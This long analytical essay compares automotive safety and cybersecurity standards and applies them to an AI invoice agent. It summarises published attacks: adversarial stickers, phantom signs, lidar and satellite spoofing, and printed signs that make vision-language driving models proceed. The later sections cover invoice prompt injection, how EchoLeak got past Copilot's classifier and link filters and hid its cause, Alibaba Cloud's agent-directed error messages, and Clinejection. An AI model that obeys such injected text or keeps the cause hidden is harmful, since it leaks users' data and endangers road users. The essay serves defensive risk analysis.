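Some researchers believe that neither standard covers attacks of this kind. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) argued that ISO 21448 leaves security out and that ISO/SAE 21434 does not address specific threats such as attacks on sensors. They concluded that the safety of autonomous systems under sensor attack was "yet to be addressed". They wrote this in March 2021, five months before the final text of ISO/SAE 21434 appeared.

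That text does not support such a strong claim. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit as part of an attack path. Software that misreads a taped sign has such a characteristic, and an attacker who tapes the sign exploits it. The standard's first example of a weakness is a missing requirement or specification, which is close to what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. One flaw can therefore count under both standards. Shimizu and colleagues are right that ISO/SAE 21434 contains no instructions for sensor attacks, but it prescribes no solutions for other attacks either.

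The standard also requires the organisation to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and to keep channels open between them, for example to share information on threat scenarios and hazards. It names information technology security, functional safety and privacy. The list is open-ended, but it does not include SOTIF, the subject of ISO 21448. A company could follow these examples by having its security team talk to the people who analyse brake controller failures but not to those who train the camera software.

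Security specialists generally treat the taped sign as a security problem. HORIBA, a company that tests vehicles, describes small stickers on road signs as an attack that requires no direct access to the vehicle. Yan and Yin note that research on adversarial examples usually counts as cybersecurity. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* reports that prEN 18282, a draft European standard for high-risk AI systems, includes adversarial examples among the attacks its cybersecurity measures address.

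The gap in the standards' wording is therefore small and mainly concerns people like the teenagers with the camera. A gap in practice is easier to imagine. The safety team might see "cybersecurity threats" in its list of exclusions and drop the taped sign, while the security team might start from the assets it knows, such as keys, radio links and software updates, and not think of road signs. Both teams could then pass an audit without covering the sign. Shimizu and colleagues base their argument on the wording of the standards, not on what manufacturers do, so it is unclear how often this happens. A reviewer can check a particular company by asking each team for its entry on a tampered sign. The company has the gap if each team refers the reviewer to the other.

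### Revisions and the law

New editions are unlikely to move the boundary soon. The revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. It reached the working draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope in ISO's entry for the new edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse in the same words.

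The joint working group on ISO/SAE 21434 has also decided to keep the standard's scope unchanged in the second edition. In the presentation *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), one of the group's co-conveners, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years. External systems will remain out of scope, but the new edition should clarify the relationships with them and refer to the standards that apply to them. The group has meanwhile been preparing two supplements. One, on assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, was expected in early 2026 (Wooderson, 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). The group plans to merge the other, on verification and validation, into the second edition.

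ISO/SAE 21434 is limited to the vehicle by choice. The British specification PAS 11281, from 2018, covers the wider "connected automotive ecosystem", as the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) summarises it. PAS 11281 deals only with threats to safety, but it gives specific advice on security controls, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 gives general advice on managing risk.

Both ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 are voluntary. On the security side, legal pressure comes from UN Regulation 155, which makes a cybersecurity management system a condition for approving a vehicle type. According to NCC Group, a UN forum adopted the regulations on cybersecurity and software updates in June 2020. They became mandatory in the European Union for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the processes that such a management system needs, and the draft audit guidelines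 in ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* are based on those processes. The regulation gives a manufacturer a strong reason to have a TARA. But a management system is a set of processes, and an auditor could find them adequate even if no threat scenario mentions a road sign.

### Rating one flaw as a hazard and as a threat

If the same flaw counts under both standards, one remedy is to analyse it once for both. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes a workflow that runs HARA and TARA side by side. The paper applies it to five limitations of neural networks in the camera-based perception of a car at Level 3 or above: poor generalisation, inefficiency, and a lack of explainability, plausibility and robustness. Both analyses start from the same definition of the item. HARA is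 then used to identify malfunctions and hazards, and TARA to identify assets and threats, and each produces its own ratings and goals.

On the HARA side, the hazard for a lack of robustness is that crafted adversarial inputs cause a misclassification and then a crash. Pavlitska and colleagues gave it the worst controllability rating, since a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. Some of their TARA ratings are:

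| Threat | Feasibility, with the reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
| A crafted object in the scene adds malicious noise | Medium: physical access | High |
| Manipulated images get into the training data | High: easy injection | High |
| An object unlike the training data makes the network fail | Medium: rare input | High |
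| An implausible object leads to wrong control decisions | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |

The workflow is useful because it shows where safety and security ratings differ. Pavlitska and colleagues found that a lack of plausibility, as when a network reports a pedestrian floating in the air, has a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because attackers can provoke such errors on purpose. A safety team working alone would have ranked this problem near the bottom of its list.

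Some of the reasons in the table are too weak to justify their ratings. "Rare input" describes how often a car on ordinary roads will meet a strange object by chance, but that rarity does not hinder an attacker, who can supply the object deliberately. This repeats the exposure error from the last section in a different column. "Detectable if monitored" assumes a monitor that the car may not have. In the HARA, the adversarial hazard also has an exposure rating, which for crafted inputs can easily become a guess about how many attackers there are.

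Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They relied on their own judgment rather than incident data or a panel of experts. The workflow is worth copying, but anyone using it should write new feasibility reasons. "Needs physical proximity" is a sound reason for a road sign, because an attacker has to travel to each one. It doesn't apply to an agent that reads email, which is closer to the case of training data, where the reason given is "easy injection".

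### Using the SOTIF process for attacks on sensors

Shimizu and colleagues applied SOTIF to attacks on sensors without waiting for the safety and security standards to be aligned. They reasoned that SOTIF already deals with the performance limits of sensors, and that an attack is another way to reach those limits. Their example is a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, using radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

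They began with a safety analysis that assumes no attacker. In it, they identified control actions that would be unsafe if the system took them, omitted them, mistimed them or kept them up for too long or too short a time. They found 21 such actions, 14 related to the automatic braking, and derived 15 hazard scenarios. In one, the brakes do not work because a sensor fails. They considered attacks only after this analysis. They sorted known sensor attacks into 11 types by the events the attacks cause and linked each type to the hazards it could cause, which gave 102 attack scenarios.

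The simulation used one kind of attack, radar jamming, in a standard test where a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles as a car approaches at 25 km/h. With radar alone, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was closer or its signal was stronger. In a run with the jammer 30 metres away, the radar did not detect the pedestrian until the car was almost touching them. When the system combined radar with a camera, the car stopped in time.

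That result is encouraging, but the attacker in the simulation jammed only the radar. Known attacks also include printed patches that stop a camera from detecting objects, and an attacker with a jammer could use a patch as well.

Another experiment varied the rule for confirming an object, which requires the system to detect it in at least *M* of *N* measurements. Under the same range of jamming settings, requiring 2 out of 2 led to fewer crashes than requiring 9 out of 12, though the car sometimes braked too early. A longer window should average out random errors, but it also delays confirmation of a real pedestrian, which can make the car more vulnerable to an attack. Engineers who tuned *M* and *N* only for ordinary noise could well choose a setting that makes jamming more effective.

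With this method, a safety team can include attacks without learning a new discipline. The team derives hazards from the car's functions, and those hazards remain valid whoever causes them, so the team only has to update the list of attacks. The method does not rate how feasible the attacks are. TARA would add that rating.

Yan and Yin go further and suggest using adversarial examples to test for ordinary hazards. They propose universal perturbations, patterns that fool a network on many different images, as stand-ins for bad weather and sensor failures. This could reveal insufficiencies that nobody has listed. A network that withstands the worst pattern of a given size also withstands any snow that alters the image by no more than that amount. Testing in snow, however, doesn't show whether a network would withstand tape placed by an attacker. But a safety team that tests with adversarial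 patterns could spend months on ones that no weather would produce.

### Standards written for AI

Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. It covers poor robustness and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) presents the specification as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and leaves hazard and risk analysis to them. The table of related publications in its introduction omits ISO/SAE 21434. A perception team can therefore use the specification to make a network more robust, but needs another source for analysing who might attack the network and how.

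ISO plans to replace the specification with a series of standards. The entry for the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, dates from October 2026 and gives the subject as undesired behaviour "due to AI errors". Read literally, that would include errors an attacker provokes, unless the final text adds an exclusion like the one in ISO 21448.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, comes closer to joining safety and security. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A manufacturer that follows it would find it hard to leave the taped sign to another team's standard, because the safety argument must address the weakness.

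### One entry for the invoice agent

The invoice agent has its own version of the stop sign. The phrase that makes it pay without a matching purchase order could come from an honest supplier's template, from a bored clerk at a supplier who wants to see what an AI will do with it, or from the fraudster. The PDF may be identical in all three cases. The company does not have to copy the car makers' division, and can record the weakness once, with both estimates beside it:

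| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The agent may act on a sentence in an invoice as if it were an instruction |
| Chosen without regard to the agent | One honest invoice in 100,000 contains the phrase, so about one wrong payment of up to $500 every hundred days |
| Chosen for its effect on the agent | Feasibility high, since anyone with the address can send a PDF and try again; impact up to $500 for every invoice the agent accepts |
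| Remedy | The payment software looks up the purchase order itself and refuses to pay without a match |

The clerk belongs in the third row with the fraudster, even if the clerk is harmless, because others are likely to copy an experiment that works. The finance team can supply the figure in the second row from its records, but it needs someone who knows how attackers work to help with the third. That person should see the draft before the company decides that one wrong payment every hundred days is acceptable.

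## Checking that division against physical attacks on driving systems

The attacker with the tape was hypothetical, but researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on real signs and sensors since at least 2017. None of the attacks below requires access to the vehicle's computers.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published a method for printing stickers that hide a stop sign from object-detection software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stickers worked 63.5% of the time on the model they were made for and 18.9% of the time on other models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed limit signs.

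*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) used images instead of stickers. Two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in a Tesla Model X, treated a flat image shown for a fraction of a second as a real object. In one demonstration, a stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of an advertisement on a screen, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

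### Altered signs in front of commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether the published sign attacks work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 car models from popular American-market brands and drove them at 5 mph across the roof of a car park, past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. The alterations were meant to hide the signs and came from three published methods, including the 2018 one. Because the cars' software is secret, the team prepared each pattern using one of two public models. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, three times each.

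Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never did. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model.

Most cars on most roads would therefore read these signs correctly. But an attacker who knows which two combinations worked can print one of those patterns and wait for that model of car. The 28 failures are also weaker evidence than they look, since an attack that works 63% of the time will fail three times in a row about once in twenty. An adaptive attacker would also adjust a pattern after it failed, which nobody did in these tests.

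Wang and colleagues suspect that many attacks failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. They put a sign in each car's view for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment of the approach when the car could detect the sign. If there are *m* such moments and the attack works at each independently with probability *x*, it hides the sign with probability *x*ᵐ. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. For *x* = 50% and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

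The formula for hiding probably understates the risk, because a pattern that fools the software at 20 metres may well fool it at 15 metres too. Memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that failed twice had memory.

The same memory makes fake signs more dangerous. For one of the published methods, Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker with full knowledge of the network would succeed 45.1% of the time at hiding a stop sign and 87.6% of the time at faking one. The tests on commercial cars covered only hiding, so the 28 failures are no evidence that a car would ignore a phantom sign like the one in the advertisement.

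### A pedestrian missing from the lidar

Lidar attacks require more equipment. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds the lidar on an approaching car and aims lasers at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private test road, the researchers drove a car towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, the braking distance at that speed.

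Some newer lidars give their pulses a signature so that they can recognise their own reflections. Against one of these, an improved attack still hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The shorter-range result is hard to interpret, because at that range the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time with no attack.

Manufacturers introduced the signatures to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. This is a SOTIF problem, and solving it also made attacks harder. But a signature that is good enough to prevent accidental interference may still be simple enough for an attacker to imitate. Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to strengthen the signatures, but note that more complex ones need more laser power, which may harm people's eyes.

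The team also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when attacked. In another run, at 15 km/h, the attack made it stop for a wall that did not exist. The vehicle detected obstacles by lidar alone, and Sato and colleagues accept that combining lidar with other kinds of sensor could reduce the effect. They also accept that robotaxi companies may have their own defences.

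### From a wrong measurement to a wrong manoeuvre

Fooling one sensor is often not enough to cause a crash. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how the resulting errors would pass through the rest of the vehicle's software. If an attack removes an object from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. But researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system that combines sensors. For the other 55, a high success rate may not carry over to a complete car.

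Tracking software, which follows each object from one frame to the next, can also correct brief errors such as an occasional missed detection, so an attacker has to keep an object hidden for many frames. Sometimes an ordinary engineering choice blocks an attack. One published method makes software predict that a parked car is about to move, but Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, makes no predictions for stationary objects.

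However, tracking can make an error worse. In recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and began tracking a motorcycle instead, so the system briefly could not predict where the car would go.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a road patch that looks like dirt and causes a lane-centring system, which relies on lane detection, to steer left. Such camera software can be far more sensitive to a chosen pattern than to a random one. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how digitally altered videos affect OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, when it estimates the distance to the car ahead. Within 20 metres, random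 noise changed the estimate by 0.3 metres on average, and the strongest attack changed it by 34 metres. But on stop signs the same kind of attack did less damage than noise, so an attack that is strong on one task can be weak on another.

An attacker can also falsify the vehicle's position. Zhang and colleagues consider false satellite signals a limited threat because the signals are usually accurate only to within metres, and most vehicles also use motion sensors, lidar and cameras to locate themselves. But researchers have made such combined systems drift off the road by timing the false signals for moments when the satellite position outweighs the other sources. Lidar positioning is also vulnerable. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first real-world spoofing of a lidar-equipped robot's positioning during long-distance travel.

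### Signs that a driving model obeys

Zhang and colleagues left out driving systems built on large general-purpose models. Some of these systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. The model can read a sign on the street and may follow instructions written on it. An attack that uses such instructions is an indirect prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. They searched for a combination of sign wording and colours that would make the model choose the attacker's action, then tested the resulting signs on street images not used in the search. With GPT-4o as the model, DriveLM chose the attacker's action in 82% of these images, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the rate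 rose from 33% to 51%.

The team then printed signs for a small robot car. Another robot blocked the car's way, so the correct output was to stop. The table gives the share of camera images for which the model told the car to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking robot | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

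Signs don't always mislead a driving system. When pedestrians were crossing in front of DriveLM, it correctly stopped despite signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed", but it drove on when shown a sign with "Proceed" in slightly different colours. The models were also general-purpose, with no special training for driving, and GPT-4o is now old. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, notes that only limited work has looked at text injection in physical surroundings, so the rates for current driving systems could be quite different.

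Defending the model by stopping it from reading text would create another hazard, because vehicles have to understand road workers who hold up signs, as Burbano and colleagues point out. In edited street scenes, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that an unprotected driving model made both kinds of error, turning right because of an advertisement and driving on past a "Road Closed" sign.

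### What the domain would have recorded

The table assumes that each vehicle's domain has the four attributes listed for the Mercedes-Benz system (location, time of day, weather and speed), with values that suit the test site. The last two columns show which standard would cover the attack and which similar event, not aimed at the vehicle, would fall under ISO 21448.

| Attack | Listed attributes that stayed true | What the vehicle measured wrongly | Standard for the attack | Similar event under ISO 21448 |
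|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | All four | Whether there was a sign; no listed attribute | ISO/SAE 21434 | Snow on the sign |
| Stop sign in an advertisement | All four | Whether there was a sign; no listed attribute | ISO/SAE 21434 | An advertisement that happens to show one |
| Patch on the road | All four | Position of the lane; no listed attribute | ISO/SAE 21434 | Real dirt |
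| Lasers aimed at the lidar | All four | Whether there was a pedestrian; no listed attribute | ISO/SAE 21434 | Interference from another car's lidar |
| False satellite signals | All four, until the vehicle strays | Location | ISO/SAE 21434 for the receiver; satellites are out of scope | Poor reception |
| Instruction on a printed sign | All four | Nothing | ISO/SAE 21434, if obeying the sign counts as a vulnerability | A shop sign that reads like an instruction |

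The division between the standards works in principle, since each attack has a place in ISO/SAE 21434. The operational design domain is much less useful, because a monitor that compared the four attributes with their permitted values would find no violation in any row and so would not start the fallback. Only the satellite attack corrupts a listed attribute, and in that case the monitor would check a false position against the permitted area.

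The printed sign matters for agents because GPT-4o's mistake was to treat the sign's words as a reason to drive. In the other cases, a map or another kind of sensor can correct the measurement. Here GPT-4o had already read the sign correctly and detected the obstacle, so a second camera would only have given it the same words again.

### How often this happens on public roads

These experiments took place in car parks, on private roads, in simulation and on recorded images, so they cannot show how often people attack vehicles in traffic. An abstract of the phantom research from early 2020, reprinted by Paganini (2020) in *Phantom of the ADAS*, suggested that attackers may hold back because such attacks can expose their identity. It said the balance between exposure and use had "held" so far. People have since stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, but this is cruder interference,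 and anyone nearby can see it.

A lack of recorded attacks would be weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a phantom sign disappears after half a second, an attacker can take down a poster, and tape and snow look the same in the car's log. The argument for accepting the risk therefore has to depend on what limits an attacker, and on roads there are three such limits.

Most of the attacks are local, because an altered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. They also take time or money. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for 42 passes, or about three minutes per pass, and Sato and colleagues call their laser device costly. Other people can also see a strange poster or a person aiming equipment at traffic. An attacker therefore controls only a very small share of situations, even where an attack is almost certain to succeed.

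That makes the nonadversarial assumption false in principle but often tolerable for vehicles. Anyone whose safety argument relies on these limits should say so, because the limits can weaken. Nassi and colleagues showed that an attacker could remotely insert a phantom sign into an advertisement. An attacker who controlled a network of advertising screens could reach many junctions at once without being at any of them.

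### Which limits hold for text sent to an agent

The invoice agent has little protection from any of the three:

| | Altered road sign | Crafted invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Vehicles that pass one spot | Any company whose agent accepts emailed invoices |
| Cost of another attempt | Another drive past the sign | Another email, or another run on the attacker's own copy of the agent |
| Cost of another copy | Printing, travel and the risk of being seen | Almost nothing |
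| Who might notice it first | Drivers, pedestrians, road workers | Possibly nobody, if no clerk opens the file |
| Evidence afterwards | The sign, if it is still there | The email and PDF, if the company keeps them |

An attack success rate that looks reassuring for a car can be unacceptable for an agent. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. If 50 vulnerable cars pass an altered sign each day, the sign causes one failure every two days, and a road worker may remove it within the week. If a fraudster emails a $500 invoice to each of 10,000 companies that use the same agent, 100 of them pay, and the fraudster makes $50,000 in a morning.

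The attackers' motives also differ. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might attack vehicles to damage a company's reputation, but making a car miss a stop sign rarely earns the attacker any money. An invoice fraudster makes money from each success and can spend it on further attempts.

The attack is still partly local, because the fraudster has to find an address the agent reads, and a successful invoice takes money only from the company that received it. It takes little money or effort unless the company adds an obstacle, such as requiring new suppliers to register before their invoices reach the agent. People are unlikely to notice the attack before the payment, since the agent's purpose is to save a clerk from reading the invoices. After the payment, the company may find attacks more easily than the car maker can, because it can keep an exact copy of every invoice and search the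 archive once it knows what to look for.

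## Tracing how an agent leaves its domain while its listed attributes look satisfied

An invoice that contains the fraudster's phrase can satisfy every row of the invoice agent's domain. It reaches the right address at ten on a Tuesday morning, in English, as a PDF, for $480, and the agent handles it with the three tools it is allowed to use. A monitor checking the six rows against their permitted values would find nothing wrong, just as a monitor checking the four attributes of the attacked vehicles would find nothing wrong. Some notation helps show where the reasoning fails.

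### What six satisfied rows imply

Let *x* be a situation, which here means one invoice and everything about how it reached the agent. Let *a*(*x*) be the true values of the listed attributes, *â*(*x*) the values that the company's software measures, *S* the set of permitted values, and *C* the set of situations that the agent handles acceptably. The company wants *x* to be in *C*, but it can only observe whether *â*(*x*) is in *S*. It therefore relies on two steps:

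*â*(*x*) ∈ *S* ⇒ *a*(*x*) ∈ *S* ⇒ *x* ∈ *C*.

Inferring true values from measured ones fails whenever a measurement is wrong, and formal definitions don't remove this problem. Shakeri defines domain monitoring as checking the values a vehicle's sensors measured against the specification, and leaves measurement error to later work.

The step from true values to acceptable handling rests on testing, which supports a claim about probability:

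P(*x* ∉ *C* | *a*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ ε under ordinary use.

After 30,000 clean invoices, the company could put ε at about one in 10,000. Against an opponent, it needs the universal claim that *x* is in *C* whenever *a*(*x*) is in *S*. A single exception refutes that claim, though it may barely change the probability.

The attacker has to be able to produce the exception. An attack exists exactly when *R*, the set of situations an outsider can bring about, contains some *x* with *â*(*x*) ∈ *S* and *x* ∉ *C*. On the road, cost and distance keep *R* fairly small, but for the invoice agent it includes every PDF anyone can write and email.

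The company cannot rule out such an *x* by testing more invoices of the same kind. Suppose each invoice has a remarks field of ten words, each chosen from a thousand common ones. That allows 10³⁰ different remarks. Most are harmless nonsense, but 30,000 tests cover almost none of them.

Monitoring the same six rows more carefully would not help either. Two PDF invoices could arrive a minute apart, both in English and for $480, with only one containing the phrase. Their listed values are the same, so any rule that uses only those values must either accept both the honest invoice and the crafted one or reject both.

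Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give a reason to expect such mismatches even without an attacker. People describe a domain in human terms, such as road layout and weather, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. One object detector classified street art on a building as a bus, and a domain that lists roads and weather would not include street art. Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too much on the human description creates false confidence, and that tightening it will at best "plug a few more holes".

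They propose that engineers probe the network to find out where it really works, which in the notation above means mapping *C* directly. They are unsure how feasible this is. For ordinary failures, even a partial map would be valuable, because closing the largest gaps would remove most of the risk. It gives much less protection against a fraudster, who can use a small gap as easily as a large one.

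### Three routes through the invoice agent's table

An attacker can use three routes, which need different repairs.

A measurement is falsified when the software records a permitted value but the true value is not permitted. Suppose the language check classifies a whole document by its most common language. A fraudster writes an invoice in English and adds one sentence in French instructing the agent to approve it. The check returns "English", even though the invoice contains French, which the company never tested the agent on. Checking each sentence separately would have triggered the fallback.

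An omitted condition is one that matters but isn't on the list, so every row can be true without it. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid a false invoice for AU$900,000 in 2024. The email came from a real supplier's address, but criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the bank details. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money. The accounts team believed the invoice was legitimate, and the invoice agent could make the same mistake with a $480 bill that matches a genuine purchase order, even while doing its task correctly. Training it to ignore instructions in PDFs wouldn't help, since the invoice contains none that it should ignore.

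In a changed task, text in the invoice alters what the agent is trying to do. The company tested the agent on paying invoices that match purchase orders. Call that task *g* and the rest of the situation *e*. After reading the fraudster's phrase, the agent pursues a different task, *g*′, which puts it in the situation (*e*, *g*′), and the tests on honest invoices did not cover that situation. This is technically an omitted condition too, because no row lists the task. But the task changes after the checks on the invoice, and the agent then works toward the fraudster's goal in every later step.

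A reviewer can tell the routes apart by considering what perfect measurements would reveal and how a careful clerk would act. Perfect measurements would reveal the French sentence. They wouldn't reveal the changed bank details, and a clerk working from the same table would miss those too. But the clerk would ignore a line telling him to skip the purchase order, because he knows that suppliers don't set his task.

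| Listed attribute | Falsified measurement | Omitted condition | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Possible if the software trusts the "To" line, which the sender writes | Who wrote the message | The agent reads the same inbox for the fraudster |
| Language | A French sentence in a mostly English document | What the English says, and whether a person can see it | The instruction can be in English |
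| File format | Another type of file named "invoice.pdf" | White text on a white page | The instruction can arrive in a valid PDF |
| Amount | $480 at the top and $4,800 at the bottom, if the check and the agent read different lines | Whether the company owes the money, and whose account will receive it | Each payment stays under $500, but there may be many |
| Tools | Difficult if the payment software keeps its own log | Why the agent is using a tool | The same three tools can pay the fraudster |
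| Hours | Difficult, because the company controls the clock | Whether a clerk is free to notice a problem | The agent obeys the fraudster during working hours |

The company can close most of the gaps in the falsified-measurement column with ordinary software. It can check the mail server's record of where a message arrived, inspect the file itself instead of its name, and have the payment software enforce the limit. The gaps in the changed-task column are harder to close. The limit in the amount row reduces the damage, but nothing in the table prevents the task from being changed.

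### A row for malicious content

A seventh row, "Content: no malicious content", would cover the fraudster's phrase, the French sentence and the changed bank details, but software that reads only the file could not reliably check it. Malice, unlike language, format and amount, is not a property of the file. If an honest supplier and a fraudster send identical files, the software must give both the same answer, even though only the supplier's file satisfies the row.

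The company could define the row by effect, excluding any content that makes the agent act wrongly. That avoids the question of intent, but an invoice would then satisfy the row only if the agent handled it acceptably. The domain would be defined as *C*, and the company would be claiming only that the agent works where it works. No test could disprove that claim, and the staff still wouldn't know which invoices to give the agent.

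Invoices are full of instructions. "Please pay within 30 days to the account below" is one, and it is the reason the supplier sent the document. If the domain were defined by form to exclude all instructions, a filter enforcing that definition would send nearly every honest invoice to a clerk.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, argues that for language models in general, a filter can't remove malicious prompts without also rejecting legitimate instructions, because an attack written in natural language uses the same ability that makes the model useful. The essay adds that attackers can include their own markers if developers mark untrusted passages, and can claim a high priority if developers rank instructions. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that nothing in a model's input marks a passage as the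 developer's standing instructions.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude only that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's language models. They give reasons to doubt that labels will work but do not prove that they cannot. A model trained to respect labels may follow fewer injected instructions, but the condition in the seventh row holds only if it follows none.

A recent incident shows that even people can find it hard to apply the word "malicious". *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. The messages asked an agent to send back the user's login name, the code repository's address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a security countermeasure against suspected automated abuse,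 and said it would stop sending them as prompts. The developer who reported the messages supplied none of the data, and there is no sign that any agent did.

The developer's checks, run from one machine, found a valid certificate for the provider's domain, so a listed attribute requiring a genuine sender would have been satisfied. Whether an attribute about malice was satisfied would have depended on whether one accepts the provider's explanation. The developer had asked the cloud service an ordinary question and received an attempt to redirect his agent, which is reason enough to keep the message from the agent, whatever the motive.

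### What a detector adds

A detector, such as a second model that looks for injected instructions, gives the seventh row a measured value, so the condition is no longer missing from the list. But the software measures the condition from text that the attacker writes, which means the attacker can try to falsify the measurement.

This is still an improvement. The detector can block phrases that fraudsters copy from each other and alert the company to attempted fraud. It also forces attackers to make more attempts, although sending another email takes little effort. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each of twenty different crafted invoices, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can improve those odds by finding a version it misses before sending anything.

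The detector therefore supports a lower estimate of how many known attacks will succeed, but not the claim that the agent can handle every invoice in the domain. The payment software's purchase order lookup comes closer to supporting a claim about every case, though only for one kind of harm, because it blocks unmatched payments without judging the text.

### Two products that followed an outsider's text

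EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker with no access to Copilot sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material, and the instructions made it put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's software tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

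The attack had to get past several safeguards:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier for injected prompts | The email read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient |
| Removal of external links from answers | The filter did not recognise an alternative way of writing a link |
| No leak unless the user clicks the link | An image loads automatically |
| Images only from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the attacker's address |

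The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer contained no clue to the cause.

Suppose Microsoft had listed the conditions of Copilot's domain as the invoice table does: an authenticated employee asks the question, Copilot reads only what that employee may read, it has no tool for sending email, and images come only from approved web domains. All four conditions stayed true during the attack, but the attacker's text changed Copilot's task from answering the employee to collecting secrets for an outsider. The list had no condition on who wrote the emails that Copilot retrieved.

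Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to extract data from a production system. This describes what the researchers' exploit could do. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before public disclosure.

The makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort the issues that people filed on GitHub. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit this agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker used the same flaw eight days later to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For eight hours, anyone who updated the tool also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

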